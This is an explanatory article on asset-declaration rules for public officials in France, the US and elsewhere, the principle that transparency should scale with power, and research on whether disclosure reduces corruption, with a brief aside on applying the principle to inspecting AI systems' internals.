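# Financial disclosure by public officials and the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows

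## What does it mean to say that privacy shrinks as power grows?

Many countries require people in high public office to report what they own, what they owe and what they earn outside the job. This is called financial disclosure, or asset declaration. Inspectors and voters use the reports to look for conflicts of interest (private interests that could improperly influence how an official does the job) and for wealth that a salary cannot explain. France publishes its ministers' declarations. One by Sébastien Lecornu, who headed the French government in April 2026, lists a current account holding €8,378 and two life-insurance policies worth €274 and €7,049. It is on the website of the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which checks French officials' declarations.

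An ordinary clerk in a French ministry can keep their savings private, because only certain posts in the state civil service require a declaration of assets, according to the *Circulaire du 27 juillet 2017* (Ministère de l’action et des comptes publics, 2017).

The scaling principle is that the more power someone holds, the less privacy they should have and the more transparent they should be. Versions of it appear in libel law, privacy law, banking rules and company law, mostly without a name.

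### Where the principle comes from

The best-known wording comes from Sunil Abraham's *Privacy vs Transparency* (2015), written while he was at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore. He was addressing campaigners for privacy and for open government, many of whom believed that one side could gain only at the other's expense. He thought the conflict disappeared once people took power into account. He wrote that "privacy protections must be inversely proportionate to power", while "transparency requirements should be directly proportionate to power".

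Abraham also wanted to apply the principle through the public interest test that existing law already contains. Most privacy laws make an exception for the public interest, so a newspaper may print a private fact if the public has good reason to know it. Under transparency laws, an official can refuse to release a record that would invade somebody's privacy, unless release is in the public interest. Courts and regulators decide what passes the test in both cases. If they take a person's power into account, the two bodies of law stop conflicting.

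Half of the formula came from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Abraham's article first appeared without crediting him. The version on the Centre for Internet & Society's site includes an apology to Assange and thanks Micah Sifry for pointing out the omission. Sifry co-founded the Personal Democracy Forum, a conference on technology and politics at which Assange had spoken. Sifry's *WikiLeaks, Assange, and Why There's No Turning Back (Exclusive Excerpt)* quotes Assange as saying in January 2011, "Transparency should be proportional to the power that one has." Assange reasoned that greater power creates greater dangers for other people, and so more need for openness, and that openness is more dangerous for weaker people. His point about weaker people already contains the substance of the privacy half of Abraham's formula.

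Assange in turn drew on the cypherpunks, a movement of programmers and activists who promoted cryptography, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Patrick Anderson's *Cypherpunk Ethics* dates the movement to September 1992, when about 20 people met in a living room near Berkeley to discuss threats to privacy from computer networks. The founders chiefly wanted to shield individuals from governments and corporations. Assange, who had spent his youth breaking into institutional computer networks in Australia, joined in the mid-1990s and saw that encryption could also protect people who leaked documents from inside powerful organisations.

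The two concerns meet in the maxim "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful". The biographical note on Assange in *Cypherpunks* (Assange, 2012), a book of his conversations with three fellow activists, calls this "the traditional cypherpunk juxtaposition". The maxim may be newer than "traditional" suggests, because Anderson cites the same book for it and describes it as a synthesis of the founders' defence of privacy with Assange's call for transparency. It is cruder than Abraham's formula because it sorts everyone into two groups, whereas a proportion implies a scale.

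### Privacy, transparency and accountability

Eric Hughes, a founder of the cypherpunk movement, defined privacy in its manifesto as "the power to selectively reveal oneself", and Anderson starts from this definition. It makes privacy a matter of control over what one reveals. A woman who chooses to tell all her friends her salary has lost no privacy, but an official who must hand her bank statements to an inspector has lost some, even if the inspector never reads them. The definition suits the laws on officials' finances well, since all of them take a choice away from the official.

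Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a person or an organisation. Anderson uses the word more narrowly, in reply to critics who accuse the cypherpunks of a double standard for wanting privacy for themselves and openness for everybody else. In his scheme, individuals have privacy or, when others hold their data, vulnerability, while institutions have transparency or, when they hide what they do, secrecy. The scheme works for a ministry and a citizen, but it is less help with a minister, who is an individual with a savings account and also holds the institution's power. Assange's sentence about "the power that one has" covers people as well as institutions, and transparency has that wider sense here.

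A person is accountable when they owe an explanation of their conduct to somebody who can ask questions, reach a judgement and impose consequences. French members of parliament are accountable for their declarations in this sense. According to HATVP's brochure for members (2024), the authority can report a missing declaration to the governing bureau of the member's chamber. Members recover their campaign expenses only if they file their asset declarations on time, and those who leave out a substantial part of their assets or interests face a penalty of three years in prison.

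Transparency and accountability can each exist without the other. A government could post every minister's bank balance online but give nobody the power to act on the information, although voters could still react at the next election. An inspector can also question and report an official whose file the public never sees. People who say that powerful people should be transparent often want accountability, and hope that transparency will bring it about.

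### Who, what, to whom and for how long

Two countries can both accept that privacy shrinks as power grows and still have very different laws, because the principle doesn't specify whom a rule covers, what they must disclose, who can see it, or when the exposure ends.

Office is the easiest test of who counts as powerful, because a legislature can list the posts. The main alternatives are fame, wealth and the capacity to do harm, and they pick out different people. A film star may be famous without being able to order anyone to do anything, and a bank regulator may hold great authority but be unknown outside the industry. A laboratory technician with access to a dangerous virus could do more damage than most ministers without having fame, wealth or high office. Assange's reasoning starts from the dangers that power generates, so it points towards the capacity to harm. Tim Davies, then a researcher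 at the Web Foundation, preferred to judge power by role. His essay for the philanthropic organisation Luminate, *Getting Strategic About Openness and Privacy*, shortens Abraham's maxim to "Transparency should be proportional to power, privacy inversely so", and applies it to people who hold public office, own companies or bid for public contracts.

Abraham's own example shows how much the principle depends on who counts as powerful. India was building Aadhaar, a system meant to give every citizen an identity number tied to biometric data such as fingerprints, partly to stop fraud in subsidy programmes. Abraham proposed giving the numbers to politicians and bureaucrats instead of ordinary citizens, because he thought the large-scale corruption happened higher up. But clerks are bureaucrats too, so his proposal would have treated a clerk the same as a minister.

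What the powerful must disclose is a separate question, and it could include their finances, conduct, health and thoughts. An asset declaration may show what could tempt an official but not what the official did on a given day, while a register of meetings does the reverse. Health affects whether someone can do the job at all. No financial disclosure law covers an official's thoughts, however high the office.

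Greater openness can also focus on the wrong information. India's government introduced biometric attendance checks for its bureaucrats, with a website where citizens could see who arrived late or left early. Abraham dismissed this as "bean counting", because a corrupt official can still be punctual. He thought it mattered more whom bureaucrats meet and which documents they handle. The fuller version of his article, on the Centre for Internet & Society's site, adds that some of the bureaucrats protested, legitimately in his view, and that public access to the attendance website ended as a result.

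Who can see a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. A confidential filing goes only to ethics officers, while a public filing is open to anyone, and some arrangements fall in between. A voter who wants to see what a French member of parliament owns has to go to the prefecture, the local office of the central government, in the member's constituency. In the United States, Sifry recalls, the chief of staff to a member of Congress was furious with him at a dinner because a site called LegiStorm had put her disclosure form online, with her salary, her bank and retirement account records and her home address. The form had always been public in the sense that anyone could read it in a basement office of the Capitol. Putting it online did not change its legal status, but it increased the number of people likely to read it. Sifry favoured publication but accepted that private details with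 no reason to be in public view should be removed first.

Many people may also have access to restricted data. In the conversations that Assange published, Jacob Appelbaum, an American privacy activist, asked how anybody could call data private when a million people with security clearances could read it. Assange corrected the number to 4.3 million and said that such data was secret only from the powerless.

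The slogan gives least guidance on how long disclosure should last. In April 2026 HATVP (2026) published the declarations of 30 members of Lecornu's government, which stay online until each member leaves office. In the 2017 French presidential election, HATVP recounts, all the candidates' declarations were public until the end of the first round, and then only those of the two remaining candidates. The winner's stays up until the end of the presidential term. In these cases, disclosure lasts only as long as a person holds or seeks power. Some people want it to be permanent. When the same book of conversations turns to the archives left by the fallen regimes of Tunisia and Egypt, Andy Müller-Maguhn, a German hacker, says he can understand that people did not want their personal records released. Assange answers "once a rat, always a rat", apparently meaning those who had informed for the security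 services.

A legal time limit also has a practical weakness, because the authority can take a page down but cannot collect the copies readers have made. Sifry made the general point in 2011 that nobody controls the sharing of data once it is digital.

### Steps and slopes

Taken literally, Abraham's formula that privacy is inversely proportionate to power means that somebody with twice the power has half the privacy, and that every small promotion reduces it a little. Legislatures have no unit for measuring power, so statutes use steps. They name ranks or set thresholds, such as a salary grade or a town's population, and treat everybody on the same step alike. HATVP's *Les règles de publicité des déclarations de patrimoine et d’intérêts* (2020) sets out the French steps, with one rule for assets and another for outside interests such as directorships.

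| Who files | Declaration of assets | Declaration of interests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the government | Online | Online |
| Members of parliament, and French members of the European Parliament | At the prefecture | Online |
| Heads of local government | Not public | Online |
| Members of the HATVP's own board | Online | Online |
| Everyone else who must file | Not public | Not public |

The clerk files nothing, so she falls below the bottom row. The scale has two dimensions, the kind of information disclosed and who can see it. For example, a head of local government discloses interests to the public but assets only to the inspectors. The scale also doesn't strictly follow power. Members of the HATVP's board don't command an army or write a budget, yet they disclose as much as the prime minister, presumably because they inspect everyone else.

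Disclosure rules that increase in steps let people know in advance which rule applies to them. But two officials with nearly the same influence can face very different rules because one sits just above a threshold, and an adviser with no formal rank may not be covered at all. A smooth scale would avoid these abrupt differences, but somebody would have to judge each person's power case by case. Courts do something like this when they weigh a person's prominence against the harm of a particular story.

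The principle can either require powerful people to disclose information or weaken their protection when others publish about them. Asset declarations by ministers take the first form, in which the official must produce the information and silence is an offence. Judges mostly deal with the second form. In American libel law, for example, public figures are people outside government whose prominence or part in a public controversy lowers their protection against defamation. A celebrity need not tell newspapers anything, but may find it harder to win in court if a newspaper prints something false.

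The two forms of exposure can fall on different people. A senior civil servant who files confidentially has a duty to disclose but may still have strong protection against the press. A celebrity has no such duty but may have little protection against the press. Accepting the scaling principle for one form does not commit someone to accepting it for the other, since making people hand over information demands more of them than letting others publish what they find.

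People have begun to ask the same questions about AI systems, partly because developers can read some of a system's internals, whereas no inspector has comparable access to a minister's mind. These internals include activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input, and reasoning traces, the text some systems write before they answer. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, think future systems may have moral status, which would mean that they matter for their own sake and that people could wrong them. If so, reading their internals might need a justification. Anyone who wants to apply the scaling principle to such a system has to say what its power consists in. Two candidates are autonomy, or how far the system acts without human direction or approval, and influence, or how much its outputs and actions change what happens to people. They also have to say whether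 to open the internals or only a record of actions, whether to give access to the developer, an inspector or everyone, and for how long.

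## Which officials must disclose their finances, and how much at each rank?

Senior officials in the United States have had to report their finances publicly since the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. According to the rulemaking notice *Executive branch regulations*, this was the country's first public disclosure requirement. The Act only allowed the President to require confidential reports from less senior staff, and for more than a decade that system ran separately under an older executive order.

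Both systems now come under part 2634 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of federal agency rules. The current text is online as eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018). The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes these rules and reviews the reports of the most senior people, while ethics officials in each department review the rest.

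The American reports are meant to prevent and detect conflicts of interest, and under the regulation they "are not net worth statements". Officials leave out their federal pension and any home they don't rent out. The reports therefore can't show whether an official has grown richer than their salary allows, which is one thing French inspectors check.

### Rank and duties

The President, the Vice President and everyone in a post above GS-15 must file the public report, OGE Form 278e. GS-15 is the top grade of the General Schedule, which sets the pay of most white-collar federal staff. Civilians on other pay scales must file if their pay is at least 120% of the lowest GS-15 salary. Military officers must file if they are at pay grade O-7 (brigadier general or the naval equivalent) or above.

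A few kinds of officials must file publicly whatever their pay, including administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside agencies, and political aides in confidential or policy-making jobs. OGE can excuse an aide who has no part in policy. In an example from the regulation, a GS-14 special assistant must file because she analyses policy options and presents recommendations to superiors.

Below the pay threshold, whether employees must disclose their finances depends on their duties. Staff at GS-15 or lower file the confidential report, OGE Form 450, if they use significant judgement without close supervision in work such as awarding contracts, managing grants or regulating companies. A contracting officer who draws up requests for bids on his own judgement files one, as does an environmental engineer who can order a factory to stop releasing effluent. A GS-13 employee who gives grant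 applications their first review normally doesn't, because two superiors check his recommendations before the chairman decides. A GS-5 assistant who types procurement documents doesn't either.

An official's rank mostly determines whether the public can read their report. Below the threshold for public reports, whether someone has to file at all depends on their duties, so a contracting officer may have to file when a better-paid reviewer does not. Even an unpaid expert who advises an agency on medicines at four meetings a year must file a Form 450.

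### What officials report

Officials who file Form 278e list investments and business property worth more than $1,000, debts above $10,000, outside positions, agreements about future jobs, and gifts totaling more than $480 from one source. They report salaries from outside government and gross business income as exact amounts, and assets and most investment income as ranges.

The asset bands start at $1,001 to $15,000 and $15,001 to $50,000, and rise in steps to a band of $25 million to $50 million. Any asset worth more goes into a single band, "over $50 million". Officials may give an exact figure instead but don't have to, so the bands are least informative about the largest fortunes. A golf course worth $51 million and a company worth $5 billion can both be reported in that top band.

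Form 450 requires much less. The filer names each company whose shares they own but gives no value, and leaves out bank accounts, Treasury bonds and diversified mutual funds, which one official's decisions are unlikely to affect.

Both forms cover the filer's family, so a spouse who holds no public power also loses some privacy. On Form 278e, an official must report the assets, debts and trades of a spouse and dependent children along with their own. If an official's husband earns $50,000 as a bank teller, the report lists the bank but not his pay. The highest value band for an asset he alone owns is "over $1 million". A couple can keep a spouse's separate investments off the form only if the official knows nothing about them, contributed nothing to them and gains nothing from them. Couples who live together or share expenses fail that test.

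Public filers must also report their trades during the year under the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act, or STOCK Act, of 4 April 2012, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2016) explains. An official must report any trade above $1,000 in stocks, bonds or similar securities within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after the trade. If a broker's statement arrives on 10 October listing all of September's trades, one report by 15 October meets every deadline. Treasury bonds and widely held funds are exempt, and Form 450 filers don't report trades.

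The President, the Vice President and most officials who need Senate confirmation must disclose the mortgage on their own home, but career senior executives don't have to. Higher rank doesn't always mean more disclosure, though. A Cabinet nominee must name clients who paid more than $5,000 in a year for the nominee's services, but the regulation exempts the President and Vice President from this requirement.

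### Who reads the reports

Anyone may read a Form 278e, but for most officials' reports the reader must first apply in writing and give a name, occupation and address. It is illegal to use a report to set someone's credit rating, to solicit money or for most commercial purposes, with an exception for the news media. Agencies normally destroy reports after six years. The highest officials' reports are posted online. Congress extended online posting to all public filers in 2012 but cut it back the next year. Intelligence officers can keep their reports from the public if the President finds that disclosure would harm the country. Form 450 reports stay inside the government unless a federal court orders their release or the Privacy Act permits it.

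An ethics official normally reviews each report within 60 days. The reviewer takes the entries at "face value" unless there is an obvious gap or the reviewer knows something that contradicts them. The reviewer compares the listed interests with the filer's duties, so a filer who hides an asset may well go undetected. If the reviewer finds a conflict, the filer usually has three months to fix it, for example by selling the asset or staying out of certain decisions.

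### The same shares at four ranks

Suppose four officials each own $200,000 of shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker: a contracting officer who buys computers for a government department, a senior executive who runs an office that licenses chip exports, the Secretary of Commerce, and the President.

| Holder | What the report shows | Who can read it | Reports trades within 45 days | Must stay out of decisions about Nvidia |
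|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Company name, no value | Ethics officials, sometimes a supervisor | No | Yes |
| Senior executive | Company name, "$100,001 to $250,000" | Anyone who applies | Yes | Yes |
| Secretary of Commerce | The same | Anyone, online | Yes | Yes |
| President | The same | Anyone, online | Yes | No |

The duty to stay out comes from section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. Under that section, an executive branch employee commits a crime by taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Particular matters include contracts, licences and rules aimed at an identifiable group such as chipmakers, but not broad policy, so the Secretary of Commerce could still help design a general tax reform. OGE exempts small holdings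 in listed companies, but a $200,000 holding is well above its limits.

The first three officials can solve the problem by selling their shares, and OGE can issue a certificate that lets them postpone the capital gains tax. They may also obtain a waiver or put the shares in a qualified blind trust, where an independent trustee manages the money and may not tell the owner how it is invested. Because the owner knows which shares went into the trust, Section 208 still applies to those shares until the trustee reports that they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000. After OGE certifies the trust, the official no longer reports its individual holdings.

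The Secretary of Commerce faces more scrutiny than the senior executive, because OGE and a Senate committee both examine a nominee's report before confirmation. If a confirmed secretary later refuses to resolve a conflict, OGE refers the matter to the President, but it has no higher official to whom it could refer a president's own case.

### The exemption at the top

A definition in the same chapter of the criminal code exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges from section 208. The President therefore discloses at least as much about the Nvidia shares as anyone in the table, but is the only one free to take part in official decisions that affect them. Bribery and insider-trading law still apply to the President. OGE certifies that a president complies with "applicable laws and regulations", but these don't include section 208, the main conflict-of-interest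 law, so the certificate chiefly confirms that the form is complete.

The usual defence is that nobody can stand in for these officials. A department can give a contract to another contracting officer, but executive power belongs to the President, and a member of Congress who abstains leaves constituents without a vote. Under House rules, members should not vote where they have a direct financial interest, but they generally decide for themselves whether they have one.

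This argument works against a duty to step aside, but it is much weaker against a duty to sell assets or use a blind trust, since a president who owned only Treasury bonds could decide everything without stepping aside. Defenders can reply that a family property company is hard to sell, and that Congress may lack the power to add conditions to an office whose qualifications the Constitution sets. The first reply doesn't apply to Nvidia shares, which a president could sell in a day.

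A separate civil statute bars judges from hearing a case if they, a spouse or a child at home own even one share in a party to it, although holdings through mutual funds generally don't count. A president, by contrast, may set export rules for Nvidia while owning millions of dollars of its stock.

Litigants used to have trouble finding out what judges owned. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that many federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Congress responded with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022. Judges must now report trades on the same timetable as other public filers, and the federal courts publish the judges' reports in a searchable online database. Bankruptcy judges and Supreme Court justices have the same duty, so it depends more on function than on rank.

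### The President's reports in 2026

Donald Trump's annual report for 2025 was due on 15 May 2026. According to the reviewers' comments on his *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), he had a 45-day extension, and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) received the report on 29 June, the last day of the extension. OGE's *Now Available* shows that the agency posted it the next day, along with the Vice President's.

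Trump's report ran to 927 pages. AP's *Trump filing shows he took in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses* (2026) put his cryptocurrency income at nearly $1.2 billion, while The Straits Times' *Trump reports at least US$1.4 billion in 2025 crypto earnings* (2026) counted at least $1.4 billion. The higher total includes $197 million from selling a stake in one company, which probably accounts for most of the difference. Newspapers could calculate these totals because the report lists business receipts as exact amounts, but AP noted that it gives revenue, not profit.

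Trump's wealth is much harder to work out. He placed more than two dozen assets in the "over $50 million" band. ProPublica's *Donald J. Trump*, a page in the non-profit newsroom's database of officials' disclosures, puts the total of the bands at $2.5 billion at the low end and at least $5.2 billion at the high end. Forbes estimated his fortune at $6 billion, and the Bloomberg Billionaires Index at $7.6 billion.

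Trump reports his trades separately, and some of those reports have been late. His *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026) lists an Nvidia purchase of between $1 million and $5 million made on 10 February. The 45-day limit for reporting that trade ended on 27 March, and an official signed off on the report on 13 May. In their comments on his annual report, reviewers noted late fees for other trades that he had not reported on time.

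Trump's latest report came out on 19 November 2026 and covers September. Mollman (2026), in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, counted 751 transactions, including two Nvidia purchases on 2 September. Trump signed the report on 1 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump bought Nvidia shares worth up to $265,000* (2026), which relied on Reuters. Unless he had an extension, he reported the 2 September trades about two weeks late. Mollman puts the most he could have spent on Nvidia that month at $380,000 and Hindustan Times puts it at $265,000, presumably because they counted different entries.

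The White House says that outside firms run the portfolio, that computer models copy share indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. Nothing in the report contradicts this. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Mollman he worried that a president might trade on secret government information or choose policies that raise the value of what he owns. Independent managers address the worry about secret information but not the one about policy, because Trump signs a list of his holdings. He wouldn't see such a list if he had a qualified blind trust.

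ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) describes his holding at the end of 2025 and notes that it was a small part of his portfolio and that many investors own the shares. In November 2026, his administration announced new limits on shipping advanced chips to Southeast Asia. A Commerce Secretary with $12 million in Nvidia would have had to sell the stock, get a waiver or leave that decision to somebody else.

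### Other scales

International law leaves these choices to each country. Article 8 of the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which the General Assembly adopted in 2003, requires states to "endeavour, where appropriate" to have officials declare outside work, investments, assets and large gifts that could create a conflict of interest. Article 52, in the chapter on recovering stolen money, requires states to "consider" setting up financial disclosure systems for "appropriate public officials", with penalties for those who don't comply. States must also consider sharing the information with foreign investigators. Neither article specifies which ranks should file or whether the public should see the reports.

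The American forms are closer to the purpose of article 8, since they leave out much of what an investigator would need to trace unexplained wealth. Ukraine's 2014 anti-corruption law serves both purposes, and its requirements vary little by rank. Most officials complete the same detailed declaration of income and property, which goes into a public online register that omits details such as home addresses. Ukraine closed the register to the public after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and reopened it in late 2023, with exceptions for people in military and security work. A Ukrainian contracting officer has to publish the information that an American one gives only to the ethics office, along with much more.

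## Does making officials declare their assets reduce corruption?

Governments have adopted financial disclosure laws much faster than researchers have tested them. *Do Mandatory Asset Declarations Reduce Corruption?*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, notes that only a few studies exist and that the popularity of these laws does not show that they work. Declarations played an important part in the impeachment of chief justices in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, but the post suggests that such cases are rare and may not be typical.

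### What disclosure could change

Disclosure might reduce corruption by exposing it, by frightening officials out of it, or by changing who seeks office.

Asset declarations usually help expose officials when they conflict with other evidence about their finances. Argentina's economy minister, Felisa Miceli, resigned because she couldn't reconcile her declaration with US$80,000 in cash found in the private bathroom of her office. Nicolas Nogueras had to resign as vice president of Puerto Rico's senate because his filings did not explain where he got $50,000 for the down payment on a second home. *Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) describes both cases and cites then-recent newspaper accounts of members of parliament in more than 20 countries who faced criticism or discipline over inaccurate declarations. Neither Miceli nor Nogueras had declared the suspicious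 money, but their declarations helped expose them by providing a record that later facts contradicted.

Deterrence depends on whether officials expect someone to check their declarations. A minister who expects an inspector to compare this year's form with last year's may turn down a bribe because the money would be hard to hide. American reviewers mostly take entries at face value, so an American official has more reason to fear a reporter than an ethics office. Deterrence is hard to observe because an official who refuses a bribe usually leaves no record of it.

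Disclosure can also affect who runs for office. People with money they can't explain may stay out of politics, but so may honest people who don't want strangers to know what they own. Djankov and colleagues point out that privacy protects well-off politicians from hostile coverage, and even from robbery or kidnapping, which might bring more qualified people into politics. A disclosure law could therefore make candidates more honest but less qualified.

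Each of these possibilities would produce different evidence. If exposure works, cases against officials should rise after a law comes in, which could make a country look more corrupt for a while. If deterrence works, the same officials should behave better. If the law changes who runs, the list of candidates should change, even if officials who stay in office behave as before.

### Comparing countries

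Gokcekus and Mukherjee compared 42 countries in an early study for the *Global Corruption Report 2006*. According to a reading guide from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, they found less corruption in countries that checked officials' declarations, let the public see them, or had an anti-corruption body that could prosecute offenders. Corruption was lower still in countries that both checked and published the declarations.

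The guide describes the data as "somewhat outdated", and the sample is small for such a detailed finding. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, which leaves an average of about five countries per combination. A few unusually clean or corrupt countries could change the result.

Djankov and colleagues worked with a team of World Bank lawyers to gather more than 1,000 laws and regulations on disclosure by members of parliament in 175 countries, as of June 2008. In 109 countries the law required members to disclose something. To find out what the public could see, the researchers asked for the completed forms of the speaker and the first four members in alphabetical order. They obtained forms in 55 countries but failed in 13 others, including Mexico, Peru and Uganda, even though the law there provided for some public access.

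They also measured how much information each country asked for by combining the blank forms of 106 countries into a single "universal" form and scoring each country against it. A country got one point for an item if members had to give separate values, half a point if they gave only a total, and nothing if the form left the item out. Canada, for example, scored 0.58 out of 1 for the asset values its members reported to the official registry, and zero for the asset values the public could see. Across the countries that required disclosure, the public could see less than 15% of the potentially useful information on average.

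Countries where the public could get officials' disclosure forms had lower perceived corruption and better government on several measures. Confidential filing showed no such relationship. Djankov and colleagues also found some evidence that disclosing the sources of an official's money, such as companies, lenders and employers, was more consistently associated with good government than disclosing the amounts. If so, the wide value bands on American public reports may matter less than they seem to, because those reports name the companies.

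### Why the correlations don't settle the question

Djankov and colleagues say they cannot interpret their correlations as cause and effect. Countries that are richer or more democratic, or that have a free press, disclose more, and they may have less corruption for other reasons. Researchers can adjust statistically for such differences, but only for the ones they have measured. Low corruption could also lead to more disclosure, because honest members of parliament have less reason than corrupt ones to vote against publishing their finances.

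Another difficulty is that the researchers measured public access by whether someone could get the speaker's form from a government office. An office that can provide the form keeps its files in order and follows its own rules, which is already a sign of good government, whatever effect the form has on the speaker. Djankov and colleagues also tried measures based on legal requirements, and report that these "turn out not to matter". Publication may help only where officials carry it out, or well-run countries may simply be better at handing over documents.

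The dates don't help separate these explanations. The corruption scores are averages for 2003 to 2007, and the scores for the risk that a government will seize private property cover 1982 to 1997, while the legal survey describes June 2008. Many of the laws must have been older than the survey, but a survey from one date can't show whether government improved after a country began publishing officials' disclosures.

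The World Bank's blog post announcing the results, *Disclosure by Politicians*, was less cautious and said that public availability "matters". The Sunlight Foundation's *Why asset disclosures matter for politicians* (2013) made the limits of the results clear, even though the foundation campaigned for open government in Washington and the results supported its cause.

The corruption scores also have weaknesses. Both sides of a bribe try to hide it, so researchers can't count bribes across 175 countries and rely on ratings instead. Djankov and colleagues used the *International Country Risk Guide* rating, which runs from 0 to 6, with higher numbers for less corruption. It covers bribes for things like import licences and tax assessments, but it mainly measures patronage, nepotism, secret party funding and suspiciously close ties between politics and business. These are judgements about a whole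 political system, and disclosure by members of parliament is a small part of that system.

A disclosure law can also change a country's rating without changing anyone's conduct, because raters may give the country credit for passing the law or mark it down when the forms lead to scandals. Another of the study's measures, an index of government effectiveness, is scaled so that the world average is zero every year. If every country improved equally, the scores would not change.

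Comparing the same country before and after it passes a disclosure law avoids some of these problems, because it controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a long democratic history. Gustavo Vargas and David Schlutz did this for 91 countries from 1996 to 2012 in *Opening Public Officials' Coffers* (2016). They found that control of corruption tended to improve in the years after a law came in, but called the evidence tentative. The method is less reliable when reforms arrive together. A government that has just signed an anti-corruption treaty, or just replaced a corrupt government, may pass a disclosure law in the same year that it appoints new prosecutors, and the comparison then can't show which measure caused any improvement.

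The cross-country studies consistently find that public filing is associated with less perceived corruption, but none can show that it causes the difference. I put more weight on their practical lesson that a filing rule achieves little if nobody checks the forms or can access them.

Checking declarations takes staff, so governments have a practical reason to ask more of senior officials. Transparency International's guide summarises Rick Messick's 2009 advice that governments should concentrate on the most senior officials and make false reporting a crime in its own right. His advice drew on the World Bank's work with countries setting up disclosure systems. World Bank authors gave similar advice the next year, recommending a limit on the number of people who file. An agency with ten inspectors can examine 200 ministers and judges properly, but if 200,000 clerks must file too, most declarations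 will go unchecked. This argument supports requiring more disclosure from higher-ranking officials without assuming that they deserve less privacy.

### Who stops running

India's disclosure requirement allows a better test because it reached similar politicians at different times. Since 2003, after a Supreme Court ruling, candidates for parliament and state assemblies have had to file sworn statements of their assets and debts, but states vote in different years. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used these differences in *Financial Disclosure and Political Selection* (2019) and found that sitting politicians became less likely to run again after disclosure began.

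*Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), an earlier paper by the same economists, used the Indian statements to look for signs of profit from office. It compared election winners with the runners-up in the same constituencies, using people who ran again at the next election and so had filed twice. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, mainly because of winners who became ministers. The candidates reported the figures themselves. The comparison also leaves out everyone who quit after one election, so the true gap was larger if the most successful embezzlers retired.

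David Szakonyi's *Indecent Disclosures* (2023) reports a similar effect among local politicians in Russia, where fewer incumbents ran for re-election when they had to disclose their finances. Russia is a useful comparison because voters there have much less power to punish a politician than voters in India do. Local councillors in Russia may worry more that prosecutors or rivals within the ruling party will use the disclosures against them.

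Both studies support the idea that disclosure changes who holds office. Whether it improves politics depends on why people leave and who replaces them. A politician who quits may be hiding bribes or a tax problem, or may have a large legitimate fortune and fear kidnappers. The town also gains very little if the replacement is a cousin with nothing suspicious to declare.

### Trading by members of Congress

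Researchers can study trading by members of the United States Congress more precisely because share prices are public and members must report their trades. They usually build an imaginary portfolio that copies members' purchases and compare its return with the market's. If members profit from information they learn at work, the portfolio should do better than the market.

Early studies suggested that members of Congress beat the market when they bought shares. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that shares bought by senators between 1993 and 1998 beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month. Their 2011 study put the advantage for House members between 1985 and 2001 at 0.55 points a month, or about 6% a year.

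Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller reached the opposite conclusion in *Capitol Losses* (2013). They found that the whole portfolios of members of Congress trailed the market by 2 to 3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2008, so the average member would have done better with an index fund.

When the 2012 STOCK Act required members of Congress to report trades within 45 days, it was therefore unclear whether members as a group had any advantage to lose. William Belmont and colleagues (2022) studied trades after the Act and found that members did not beat the market. This can't show that the Act worked, because members may have stopped using inside information or most of them may never have traded well.

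An average over 535 members of Congress can also hide a few who do very well. In *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (2025), Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou compared members who became party leaders with similar colleagues who did not. The two groups earned about the same returns on their shares before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders beat their colleagues by 47 percentage points a year. Leaders did better when their party controlled the chamber. They tended to sell shares before regulators acted and to buy shares in companies that later won more government contracts.

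Such a large margin should be read with caution. Few members ever lead a party, so a small number of very successful trades could account for much of it, and good timing does not prove that a trade was illegal. The study still bears directly on the scaling principle. If Wei and Zhou are right, members' profits grew with their power, even though leaders file the same reports on the same timetable as newly elected members.

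The Act is rarely enforced, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Grayer, in *House passes bill to restrict lawmaker stock trading*, writes that the Act has done little to curb the practice, and cites CNN's reports of senators trading in industries that their committees oversee.

### From reporting trades to banning them

Reporting a trade doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and many in Congress have concluded that members shouldn't trade at all. Grayer notes that polls consistently show wide public support for a ban.

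On 22 July 2026 the House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act, sponsored by the Wisconsin Republican Bryan Steil, by 232 votes to 198. Only 13 Democrats voted for it. The bill would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares in listed companies. They could keep shares they already own and still buy into private companies and widely held funds. Members would have to give public notice 7 to 14 days before selling shares.

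Anyone who broke the rules would pay $2,000 or 10% of the trade's value, whichever is greater, and lose any profit. A member who bought $200,000 of Nvidia shares would owe $20,000 plus any gain. The House and Senate ethics committees would impose the fee, so members would be judging their own colleagues.

The bill's notice rule would let other investors know about a member's sale before it happens, whereas today the public learns of it up to 45 days afterward. If investors suspected that the member had bad news about the company, the price could fall before the sale. The rule would do much less about conflicts of interest, because a member could hold the same shares for 20 years and vote on the company's business throughout.

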